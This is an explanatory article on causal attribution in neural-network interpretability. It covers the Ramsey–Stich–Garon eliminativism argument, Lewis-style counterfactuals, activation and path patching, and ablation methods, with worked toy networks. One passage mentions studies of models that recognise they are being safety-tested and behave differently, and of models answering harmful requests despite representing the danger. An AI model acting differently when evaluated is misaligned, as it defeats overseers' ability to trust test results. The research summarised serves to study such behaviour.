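# Which internal features cause a neural network's output: causal attribution in interpretability

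## Having a representation and acting on it

Causal attribution in interpretability is the attempt to establish which of a neural network's internal representations produced a given output. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, such as the language of a sentence or the truth of a claim, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies such states. A trained network holds far more information than it needs for any one output. A language model that corrects a French sentence also stores the capital of Peru in its parameters, and it may represent the fact that the sentence comes from a love letter. Only some of this information affects the correction, and researchers want to know which. Since 1990, philosophers have argued over whether that question always has an answer.

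### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of many simple computing elements called units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the units that feed into it. It multiplies each incoming activation by the strength of that connection (the weight), adds up the products, usually adds a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. Units come in layers, with input units taking in the encoded input, output units carrying the result, and hidden units in between. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who wrote that hidden units "participate in representing neither the input nor the output".

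Suppose a network decides whether to take a coat. Its three input units are 1 or 0 according to whether there is rain (R), whether there is snow (S) and whether it is the weekend (W). Three hidden units compute

$$h_1=\max(0,\,R),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,S-R),\qquad h_3=\max(0,\,W)$$

and the output unit computes

$$y = h_1 + h_2 + 0\cdot h_3 - 0.5 .$$

A positive *y* means "coat". The weights are the multipliers. Snow feeds the second hidden unit with weight 1, and rain feeds it with weight −1. The weekend unit feeds the output with weight 0, and the output has a bias of −0.5.

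| Day | Input (R, S, W) | Hidden activations | *y* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weekend | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | no coat |
| Snowy weekday | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | coat |
| Rain and snow, weekend | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | coat |

Each entry in the third column is an activation pattern, the list of values that a set of units takes on one input. The patterns differ from row to row, but the weights stay the same. Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples, and people usually think of a network's knowledge as stored in them. The rule that snow calls for a coat is in this network's weights even on dry days. Ramsey and colleagues use a question about kangaroos to make a parallel point about people. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably had not thought about it today until now. What a network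 stores persists between inputs, but an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes the input that produced it.

A feature is a property that a network encodes in its activations. In the example, one hidden unit encodes "weekend", while two units together encode "something is falling from the sky", because their sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 1 whenever there is rain or snow and 0 otherwise. This sum is proportional to how far the activation pattern, viewed as a point in three-dimensional space, lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). Researchers mostly look for directions like this in large networks, because single units there often respond to several unrelated things.

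Definitions of "feature" vary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, count something as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. The weekend unit would not qualify, since its outgoing weight is zero. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a purely geometric definition in which a feature is a subspace of the activations, and further evidence is needed to establish whether it means anything. This looser definition suits an inquiry into which features cause outputs, because it does not assume that features are causally relevant. Even under the stricter definition, a feature that is causally relevant in general can have no effect on the output for a given input.

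Nobody can work out what a large language model does just by reading it like this. Most current chatbots run on transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position. Each of these components adds its result to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which later components read. The same vocabulary still applies, because these models also have weights, which persist, and activations, which are temporary.

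### Alice and Inspector Clouseau

In the last row of the table, there is both rain and snow, and either would be enough for a coat. The rain cancels the snow's effect at the second hidden unit, so setting the snow input to 0 would not change any later number in the network. Without the rain, however, the snow would have produced the same answer.

Ramsey and colleagues describe two people in similar positions. One of them, Alice, went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it from there, and she also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either desire, with its matching belief, could have caused her to go. On the common-sense view, both may have done so, or she may have gone only to see her assistant, even if she would otherwise have gone for the e-mail. On this view, there is a fact about which of these happened.

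Their other case concerns inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from either belief or from both. It is quite possible that he has long believed the hotel is closed but did not use that belief in his reasoning on this occasion.

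Ramsey and colleagues use the terms "causally active" and "causally inert". "Active" is ambiguous when applied to a network, because it also describes any unit with a high activation, and a unit can be fully active and contribute nothing, as in the case of the weekend unit. "Operative" and "passive" are less ambiguous. A representation is operative in an output if it helps produce that output, and passive if the network has it, in its weights or its current activations, but it plays no part. Both terms are relative to an output. Alice's wish to send e-mail may be passive in her going to the office and operative in her switching on the computer ten minutes later.

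The distinction between having a representation and acting on it is older than the debate about neural networks. Donald Davidson made a version of it central to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that an agent can have beliefs and desires that make an action reasonable, and can perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". For example, a driver who raises his arm near a turning may be signalling, but he may also know all about signalling and be waving to a friend. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by the later Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by showing its point, and that this has nothing to do with causes. Davidson thought an explanation also had to account for the word "because", and he saw no serious candidate other than causation.

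*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives Davidson most of the credit for making the causal view dominant again. But his argument is less secure than its reputation suggests. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks that opponents such as Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have met Davidson's challenge, and defends the causal view on a different ground: people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if reasons did not cause actions. This dispute matters little for neural networks, because no one doubts that the numbers inside a network cause its output. The open question is whether any of those causes amounts to a representation of one particular thing, so that "it gave this answer because it represented that" can be true.

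### Readable, used, used this time

Three claims about a piece of information in a network are easy to run together:

1. The information is readable. Someone who has the activations can recover it, typically with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained for the purpose.
2. The network uses the information in general. Changing it changes outputs over some range of inputs.
3. The network used it on this occasion. It was operative in this output.

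In the coat network, only the first claim is true of the weekend. The first two are true of snow, but the third is not true of it on the day with both rain and snow.

Neuroscientists found before AI researchers did that information can be decoded from a system that doesn't use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object. According to *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026), vision and language models retain a great deal of information about their input, and the later stages can suppress a given piece of it in one task, amplify it in another, or reverse its effect on the decision when the question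 changes. A finding that a network uses some piece of information therefore applies to a particular range of tasks and prompts.

Philosophers of causation describe the difference between the second claim and the third as one between general and actual causes. "Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim. "This patient's smoking caused this patient's cancer" is a claim about one outcome, and it can be false even if the general claim is true. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) argues that explanation requires actual causes and notes that most research has focused on general ones. One obstacle is that identifying actual causes is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly when the problem is large.

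Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by a similar ladder, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. On the lowest rung, some activations in a layer correlate with refusal, which shows that one can decode refusal from that layer. On the middle rung, an experimenter sets the activations by hand and lets the rest of the computation run. If the model then refuses more or less often, intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. A claim on the top rung concerns one prompt on which the model complied with a harmful request, and states what change to the activations would have made it refuse. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. They find that researchers often ignore this, and they regard top-rung claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

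An experimenter can rerun a network on the same input with a single value changed, which no one can do with Alice. But the top rung and the third claim are not quite the same. If Alice had not wanted to see her assistant, she would still have gone to the office for the e-mail. By that test her wish made no difference, although by hypothesis she went because of it.

### Why the single occasion matters

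In much of the field's best-known work, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections, that accounts for some skill across a whole set of examples. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, object that this does not explain why a model answered a given question as it did. In their examples, such an explanation matters when a doctor needs to know that a medical system's recommendation of surgery did not rest on an irrelevant cue, or when someone has to assign responsibility for a self-driving car's wrong action.

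Wu and Barez also found it harder to explain a single case than a skill as a whole. They tested GPT-2 Small, a small language model, on a standard task in which it has to identify which of two people in a sentence is the recipient of an action. They limited each circuit to 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. A circuit for the whole skill recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits found by the same method for individual sentences recovered less than half on average. Wu and Barez attribute this partly to noise in the scores that rank the connections, which averages out only over many examples. A better search improved the results. With it, circuits containing 1.3% of another model's connections recovered about 60% of that model's performance on a single multiple-choice exam question. This is encouraging, but it still leaves much of the answer unexplained.

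A model can represent the right answer without giving it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion weights 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time. Yet when a probe on its hidden activations was given one valid and one invalid conclusion at random, it ranked the valid one higher about 96% of the time. The model's output scores also reflected the difference. YES always scored higher than NO, but usually by a larger margin for valid conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues shifted the threshold on this margin by a single fitted number, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

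This model contains the information that a conclusion is invalid even when it calls the conclusion valid. The information does not change the answer, though it seems to affect the scores behind it. Whether the information counts as operative therefore depends on whether "the output" means the answer or the scores.

Harmful answers raise the same problem, with higher stakes. A model that explains how to make a poison may not have represented the request as dangerous, or it may have represented the danger without this affecting its reply. These faults need different fixes, but a developer cannot tell which one occurred just from knowing that danger can be read from the activations or that representing it generally leads to refusal. A similar problem occurs in safety tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues,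 2026) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) both distinguish whether a model recognises that it is being tested from whether it says so and whether it behaves differently as a result.

### Four positions

There are four main positions on whether the third claim can be substantiated. Ramsey and colleagues hold that asking whether one stored belief caused an output has no clear meaning in a network that spreads each piece of information over many weights and uses each weight for many pieces. Others hold that a counterfactual test settles the question, since a representation caused the output if the output would have been different without it. Stich, replying to the philosopher Andy Clark in *Radical Ascent*, acknowledges that a way of telling the causally active propositions from the inert ones would undercut the 1990 argument. A third group looks for discrete features inside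 the shared weights. Forster and Saidel gave an early example in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, where they described a concrete network meant to show that one representation can be causally active while another that uses the same units and connections is not. The fourth position is that beliefs can be real causes at a higher level of description even if nothing in the wiring corresponds to them one by one. Egan makes a comparison with physics in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, noting that quantum physics does not show that there are no tables.

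## The view that a distributed network gives the question no answer

Ramsey and colleagues argue that in certain networks it makes no sense to ask which stored belief produced an answer. This is a step in their argument for eliminativism about beliefs, the claim that there are no beliefs. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls theirs the most widely debated argument for eliminativism from connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Someone can accept the step about networks and still think that people have beliefs.

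### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for a cluster of claims about beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions, such as the belief that dogs have fur. On this view, the attitudes are functionally discrete, which Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, explains as meaning that the causal role of each can be isolated from that of every other. They are also semantically interpretable, so each is about something definite. They help to cause other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour, and they do so because of what they are about. For example, people who think that snow in the mountains will delay the train typically come to expect a late train when they learn that there is snow there.

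The evidence that common sense is committed to all this comes from ordinary remarks that nobody finds puzzling. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues grant that he could not have had this belief without knowing something about cars and refrigerators, and that acquiring it may lead him to other beliefs, such as that the keys are not in his jacket. But given that background, he can gain or lose the belief on its own. The belief can also have no effect on what he does, as when he knows where the keys are but keeps searching the bedroom. Alice's two reasons for going to the office must also be separate, as must Clouseau's two grounds for suspecting the butler, because one of each pair can have an effect while the other has none.

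Many older models of memory have this structure built in. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else. To answer a question, the model spreads activation along the links. If the search ends without reaching that node, the proposition was passive in that search, and a modeller can confirm this by tracing the activation.

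### Which networks the argument is about

Ramsey and colleagues restrict their argument to networks with three properties:

1. Storage is widely distributed. Nobody can pick out the weights, biases or hidden units that represent a particular proposition.
2. The hidden units have no comfortable symbolic reading. No single unit or small group stands for a specific feature of the world in any straightforward way.
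3. The network is a model of cognition itself, and not just of the machinery that carries cognition out.

Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, calls distributed storage "superposed", meaning that the same units and weights hold the information needed to recognise different patterns. Training also commonly produces hidden units that don't each correspond to a word in the modeller's vocabulary. Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, points out that nobody specifies what values these units should take, even during training, so there is no reason to expect such a correspondence.

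The third property concerns how people interpret a network. A computer's circuits contain nothing that looks like a sentence, yet the program running on them may manipulate sentences. If a neural network implemented the mind as circuits implement a program, discrete beliefs could exist at the level of the program even if none appeared in the wiring. Ramsey and colleagues therefore consider only networks proposed as alternatives to semantic networks for explaining memory.

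Whether today's networks are models of human cognition is still an open question. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) examines what deep learning, and large language models in particular, can contribute to the study of the mind. A researcher who wants to know why a language model gave some answer can leave that question aside, because the model itself is the object of study. But the worry behind the third property remains, because a language model might also have discrete parts under some description more abstract than its weights.

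### Sixteen sentences in four hidden units

To show what such a network looks like, Ramsey and colleagues built one, Network A, that judges whether sentences are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encode the subject of a sentence and eight encode the predicate. "Dogs" is 11000011, "cats" is 11001100 and "fish" is 11110000. The training set contained ten true sentences and six false ones:

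| Predicate | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have fur | 00001111 | true | true | not trained |
| have paws | 00110011 | true | true | not trained |
| have fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| have legs | 00111100 | true | not trained | false |
| have scales | 00110000 | false | not trained | true |
| have fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| have gills | 00000011 | not trained | false | true |

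In the usual form of such a network, the hidden activations and the output are

$$h_j=\sigma\Big(b_j+\sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big),\qquad y=\sigma\Big(c+\sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j\,h_j\Big),$$

where *x* is the input code, *w* and *v* are weights, *b* and *c* are biases, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Ramsey and colleagues set the weights and biases by backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the error in the output to find how to change each weight so as to reduce it. They stopped when every true sentence gave an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1.

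They then tried two sentences that had not been in the training set. Network A answered "true" to "Cats have legs" and "false" to "Cats have scales", so it had done more than memorize the training answers.

Network B was trained on the same sentences as Network A, plus one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would add one node. Ramsey and colleagues found that the weights of the two networks differed in many places, and they could not identify any of these differences as the new proposition.

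### The argument from distributed storage

The input codes show why nobody can point to the place where Network A stores "Dogs have fur". That sentence activates eight input units, six of which are also active for "Dogs have paws". Each input unit feeds all four hidden units, so 24 of the 32 first-layer weights that carry a signal for one sentence also carry a signal for the other. Both sentences also use the same four weights from the hidden units to the output. Whenever training adjusted these shared weights to improve one answer, it also changed the other.

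For "the network used its representation of *p*" to be true on one occasion and false on another, some state or part of the network would have to represent *p* and be able to take part in some computations but not others. In Network A, each computation involves many weights and units, and each of those helps to encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part meets this requirement, so it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role. On their view, the question has no answer, not just one that is hard to find.

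Stich's *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988) made a related point about changes of mind. Suppose someone believed that the hippie touched the debutante and now believes the opposite. A symbolic model can represent the change by adding a "not" to a stored structure. Retraining a network to answer no instead of yes generally makes small adjustments throughout its weights, and there may be no stable group of elements that represents the proposition both before and after.

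The sentences Network A was not trained on are its closest parallel to Clouseau's inference. Did it answer "true" to "Cats have legs" because it had stored that dogs have legs, or because it had stored that cats have paws? Both training sentences shaped the same weights, and every one of those weights that receives a signal contributes to the answer. Retraining without "Dogs have legs" might change the result, but that would show that the training sentence mattered, not that a stored representation of it was operative when the network answered.

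### The argument from generalisation

Ramsey and colleagues draw a separate conclusion from comparing the two networks. People ordinarily treat "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectable predicate, meaning that it picks out a real kind and so can be used in lawlike generalisations. Psychologists who build semantic networks do the same. Their models predict that some proportion of people told that the policeman arrested the hippie will remember it, however much those people differ in other ways.

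Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur. Adding or removing a few training sentences produces another network that stores it, as different from A and B as they are from each other. Ramsey and colleagues claim that these networks share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe, and that from the model builder's point of view they form "simply a chaotically disjunctive set". Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thought uses language-like symbols, suggested this way of putting the point.

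As Corbi notes, this argument would still hold if someone worked out how one particular network encodes each proposition. The finding would apply only to that network, and a science of belief needs findings that apply across believers. But explaining why one model gave one answer does not require a finding that generalises, so single answers could have identifiable causes even if the argument from generalisation is entirely right. In practice, researchers would have to find the encoding afresh in every network, and perhaps again after each round of training.

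Some evidence also counts against the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of connectionism, reports that Laakso and Cottrell devised a method for comparing activation patterns between networks with different structures. By this measure, networks trained on the same task had strongly similar patterns. Networks can therefore have weights that look unrelated but activation patterns that are related to one another in the same way. This does not identify a shared feature for any one belief, but it weakens the inference that networks with scattered weights have nothing in common.

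The comparison is also weaker than it looks because Ramsey and colleagues describe only one network for each training set. Networks trained on identical sentences from different starting weights usually end up with different weights, so the differences between A and B cannot all be attributed to the extra sentence. Training several copies on the same sixteen sentences would have shown how much the weights vary without the extra sentence.

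### A conditional thesis

van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, sets out the whole argument as three premises. Beliefs, as ordinary people understand them, are discrete and interpretable inner states that help to cause behaviour. Distributed, subsymbolic networks offered as cognitive models contain no such states. Networks of that kind correctly describe human cognition. It follows that beliefs, so understood, do not exist.

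Ramsey and colleagues defend only the claim that if these networks are right about human memory, eliminativism is right too. They do not assert the last premise, because they thought it too early to tell how well such networks would do. A reader who finds eliminativism absurd may instead conclude that the networks are wrong about human memory. Even the conditional claim depends on a further judgement, since a theory can be badly wrong about something that exists, as astronomy before Copernicus was about the planets. Caloric, the fluid that once explained heat, turned out not to exist, because nothing in the later theory resembled it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues think the same would be true of beliefs, but they admit that there is no easy measure of resemblance.

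Several critics deny that common sense makes the assumption in the first premise. Bogdan (2015), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents a dilemma. If common sense requires only that something in the head realises beliefs, much as paper transactions realise exchanges of money, then no discovery about wiring could refute it. If it requires inner sentences with parts and grammar, a network could refute it, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that ordinary people are committed to anything so specific. Van Gelder accepts that the networks contain no discrete beliefs and infers that beliefs were never inner states of that sort. He would rather revise the theory of what beliefs are than deny that they exist.

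These replies may defend the existence of beliefs, but they do much less to support causal attribution. If van Gelder is right that beliefs are not discrete inner causes, we still cannot identify an inner belief that produced an answer. Ramsey later became more sceptical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, he argued in 2007 that networks of this kind do not involve inner representations of any kind, belief-like or not.

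Corbi thinks common-sense beliefs are only partly discrete, since a large enough change in what someone knows and can do would alter the content and effects of any one belief. A network could match this if it stored most new information with small changes and had partly separate subnetworks. He would then call a representation operative when the connections that encode it are activated, and passive otherwise, often as a matter of degree. This definition still gives the question an answer, but it applies only once someone has identified the connections that encode the representation, and Corbi describes no method for doing that.

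### The concession about hidden codes

Ramsey and colleagues discuss the simpler objection that the discrete parts are there but hard to see. A word processor may scatter pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone looking at the memory's contents could not tell where the sentence was, but a person who understood the system could erase it without changing the other sentences. Perhaps Network A stores propositions in a similarly hidden way.

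They reply that they have no argument that comes close to ruling this out, and that their argument "would be seriously undermined" if someone discovered such a code. But they place the burden of proof on the critic, since the mere possibility of a code is no reason to think that it exists. They also reject one specific candidate, the proposal that the activation patterns are the beliefs. In 1993, van Gelder judged this defence apparently successful. Forster and Saidel soon disputed it with a network of their own.

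The concession turns a claim about what makes sense into one that experiments can test. The word-processor example suggests testing whether some change to the network removes one proposition and leaves the rest intact. Ramsey and colleagues report differences between the weights of their networks, but they don't report trying to remove a proposition.

In Network B, the code for "have eggs" is 11001000, and its first two digits are 0 in the code for every other predicate. The eight weights leading from those two input units therefore carry no signal for the other sixteen sentences, and setting them to zero would leave all sixteen answers unchanged. If doing so changed the answer to "Fish have eggs", the network would have a removable part for that proposition, contrary to the view that it has none. The answer might not change, because the remaining digits could be enough for "true", and the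 test is possible only because of how "eggs" happens to be coded. But the many differences between the weights of A and B don't by themselves settle whether B has such a part.

### What four hidden units can show about billions

Ramsey and colleagues call their networks "tiny toys", and critics objected that such networks could never scale up to thousands of propositions. Critics also objected that people can learn where the keys are from a single remark, without massive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues reply that their thesis is a conditional, and a conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so they "win by default" if networks like theirs turn out to be poor models of memory. This logic is correct, but the thesis would then be uninteresting, because it would not apply to any system that actually remembers things.

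Their example does show that a network can answer correctly, even on new sentences, without a separate part for each thing it gets right. So a language model's reliable answers about the capital of Peru do not by themselves show that some part of it stores that fact.

Network A may not have stored sixteen propositions to begin with. In the table of codes, the code for every predicate that is true of dogs or cats contains four or six 1s, and the code for every predicate that is true of fish contains two. A network that had learned only this regularity would get all sixteen training sentences right and would answer both untrained sentences as Network A did. Whether Network A learned this rule or something messier, it didn't need sixteen beliefs to succeed. If it stored one rule, the question of which of sixteen beliefs was active has no answer because there were never sixteen, not because the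 network spreads information over its weights.

The small size also forces sentences to share units, since four hidden units cannot give each of sixteen sentences its own. Large models have vastly more units but also vastly more to store, so they may still not store items separately. Networks also differ in how many units are active at once. For "Dogs have fur", the hidden units of Network A took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, apparently on a scale up to 100, so all four contributed to the answer. In a network whose units output exactly zero below some threshold, like those in the coat example, different inputs can activate different units. This gives "active on this occasion" a clear meaning for units, even if not yet for propositions.

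Network A also evaluates one sentence at a time and retains nothing between sentences. It cannot take two stored beliefs and draw a conclusion from only one of them, as Clouseau did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, are too weak even for short-term memory. A language model avoids this limit because it takes the text so far, including its own earlier words, as input for each new word. If a user writes that the keys are in the refrigerator, the model can use the remark a moment later with no change to its weights, and the user can delete that one sentence and run the model again. In this respect, the model's input text resembles a semantic network more than it resembles Network A. Once the model processes the sentence, however, the activations that encode its content also encode many other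 pieces of information.

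## The view that counterfactual tests identify the cause

Andy Clark's *Radical Ascent* (1991) proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. This test does not require finding a separate part of the network for each belief. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, the other half of the same symposium, illustrates the test with a man who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. He would not have called if he had not seen the crash, but he would have called even if he had not believed that cats have fur. By Clark's test, his belief about the crash therefore caused the call, while his belief about cats did not.

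Clark agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that it must be possible to say whether a particular belief caused an action, but he denies that this requires beliefs to be functionally discrete. Even if storage is, in his words, "inextricably mushy", it can be true of one belief and false of another that the action would not have happened without it. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark argues more generally that a good high-level description can group physically different mechanisms together, so words like "belief" can be useful without picking out discrete states. Stich replies that the counterfactual test fails when a second belief would have led to the same action.

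The example fits the proposal only loosely, because its counterfactual is about seeing the crash rather than believing that it happened. Changing a network's input shows that the input mattered, but not which internal representation carried its influence. Testing a representation requires changing it while keeping the input the same.

### Lewis's definition

The idea behind Clark's test goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take for granted a later version, which the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. On Lewis's definition, an event E causally depends on an event C if two things are true:

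1. If C were to happen, E would happen.
2. If C were not to happen, E would not happen.

When C and E have both happened, the first condition holds trivially and only the second needs checking. Lewis checks it by considering a situation as similar as possible to the actual one, except that C is absent.

Lewis thought that dependence was enough for causation, but he also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences connected them. Chains can give odd results, as in an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, so the boulder counts as a cause of the survival, even though the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Mueller expects many such cases in neural networks, because many units feed into each unit and many routes lead around it.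 A component can therefore affect a second component, which affects the output, without making any difference to the output.

### Swapping one activation

Activation patching is an experimental version of Lewis's second condition. Mueller's example is the agreement between a noun and its verb. After "The manager", a language model should continue with "is", and after "The managers", with "are". The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits measures how strongly it prefers one word to the other. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a particular attention head helps the model choose the right verb. There are four steps:

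1. Run the model on "The managers" and store the head's activation.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".
3. Run the model on "The manager" again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one. All later components compute their values as usual from what they now receive.
4. Record the logit difference again and see how far it has fallen.

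Researchers call "The manager" the clean input here and "The managers" the corrupted input. Write *x* for the clean input, *x*′ for the corrupted one and *M*(*x*) for the activation that component *M* takes on input *x*. Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the logit difference when the model runs on *x* with *M* held at the value *m*. The fall in step 4 is the indirect effect of *M*:

$$\mathrm{IE}(M)=Y\big(x,\,M(x)\big)-Y\big(x,\,M(x')\big).$$

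The term comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that bypasses it. Here the treatment is the change of noun, and the intermediate variable is the head.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on "The manager" and −4 on "The managers", and patching the head lowers it from 4 to 1. The head's indirect effect is 3, and the total effect is 8. The model still answers "is", so the answer does not depend on this head in Lewis's sense, but the strength of the model's preference for "is" does. Lewis later extended his account to causes that influence how or when an event happens, and a change in strength fits that version better.

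The result is about grammatical number, and not just the head, because the two inputs differ only in number. The stored activation may also encode that the noun refers to a person, or that it is the second word, but these facts are the same in both runs, so the swap should leave the information about them largely intact. The method can therefore be used even when one activation pattern encodes many things.

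### What to put in its place

"If he had not had the belief" could mean that he had no view on the matter or that he believed the opposite. Experimenters face a similar choice when they set a component's value.

In zero ablation, experimenters set a component's activation to 0. If the component never outputs 0 in normal use, later components receive something unlike anything they received in training, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. Mueller considers zero ablation generally unprincipled, except for units that are normally at 0. In mean ablation, experimenters replace the activation with the component's average over a sample of text. This removes whatever is specific to the current input, but the average may also be a value that never occurs. For example, a unit that always outputs either 0 or 10 could have an average of 5.

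Resampled ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input, as in the example of the managers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for its benchmark and cites the argument that it only gives a component values it would really take. The result depends on which other input the experimenter picks. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the other input has a randomly chosen name in place of one of these, the experiment shows how the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, which is not the same as how it produces "Mary".

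Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They took published circuits and made edited versions of the same size by swapping some of the parts. They scored each circuit by replacing everything outside it with resampled values, means or zeros and measuring how closely the model's output matched the original. Then they checked which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. On a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year, the score ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4.4% of pairs with resampled values, 6.2% with means and 53.4% with zeros. But zeros did better than means when they compared the published circuit for the Mary and John task with its edited versions. There, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 3.9% of pairs with zeros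 and 33.9% with means. Resampling had an advantage throughout, since the check on new prompts also used resampled values.

### Losing an answer and restoring it

In the example of the managers, the experimenter put a corrupted value into a clean run, which researchers call noising. They can also do the reverse, called denoising. They run the model on "The managers", give one component its activation from "The manager", and measure how far the preference for "is" returns:

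$$\mathrm{DE}(M)=Y\big(x',\,M(x)\big)-Y\big(x',\,M(x')\big).$$

Noising corrupts only one component in a clean run to see whether the model loses the answer, which roughly tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising restores only that component in a corrupted run to see whether the model recovers the answer, which roughly tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. Let *M* be one component and *B* the rest of the network, and let each be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

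| How the output depends on *M* and *B* | Effect of noising *M* | Effect of denoising *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed: *Y* = *M* × *B* | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Either enough: *Y* = max(*M*, *B*) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Effects add: *Y* = *M* + *B* | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term,

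$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(x)-Y\big(x',M(x)\big)-Y\big(x,M(x')\big)+Y(x'),$$

where *Y*(*x*) and *Y*(*x*′) are the results of the two unpatched runs. In the table, this term is 1 in the first row, −1 in the second and 0 in the third. It measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Transformers always leave room for it, because the residual stream carries information around every component. It is small when the two inputs are very similar, and it disappears when the later layers simply add up the effects.

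Noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small, with a correlation of 0.996, when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. When the names in the Mary and John task were replaced with different names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. In the same task, denoising showed almost no effect from heads that detect a repeated name, because these heads matter only when other heads are also active. A claim that a head matters is therefore incomplete unless it includes the direction of the patch and the pair of inputs.

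### Following one route

A component usually affects the output by several routes, and patching its activation changes all of them together. In path patching, the experimenter changes the value for only some of the components that receive it. This can matter in the coat network, where, on a day with rain and snow, rain activates the first hidden unit and cancels the effect of snow at the second.

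| Which hidden units receive "no rain" | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | coat |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | coat |
| Only the first | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no coat |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | coat |

Removing rain altogether does not change the output, because one route lowers *y* by 1 and the other raises it by 1. Path patching separates the two effects and shows that the coat decision depends on rain through the first unit.

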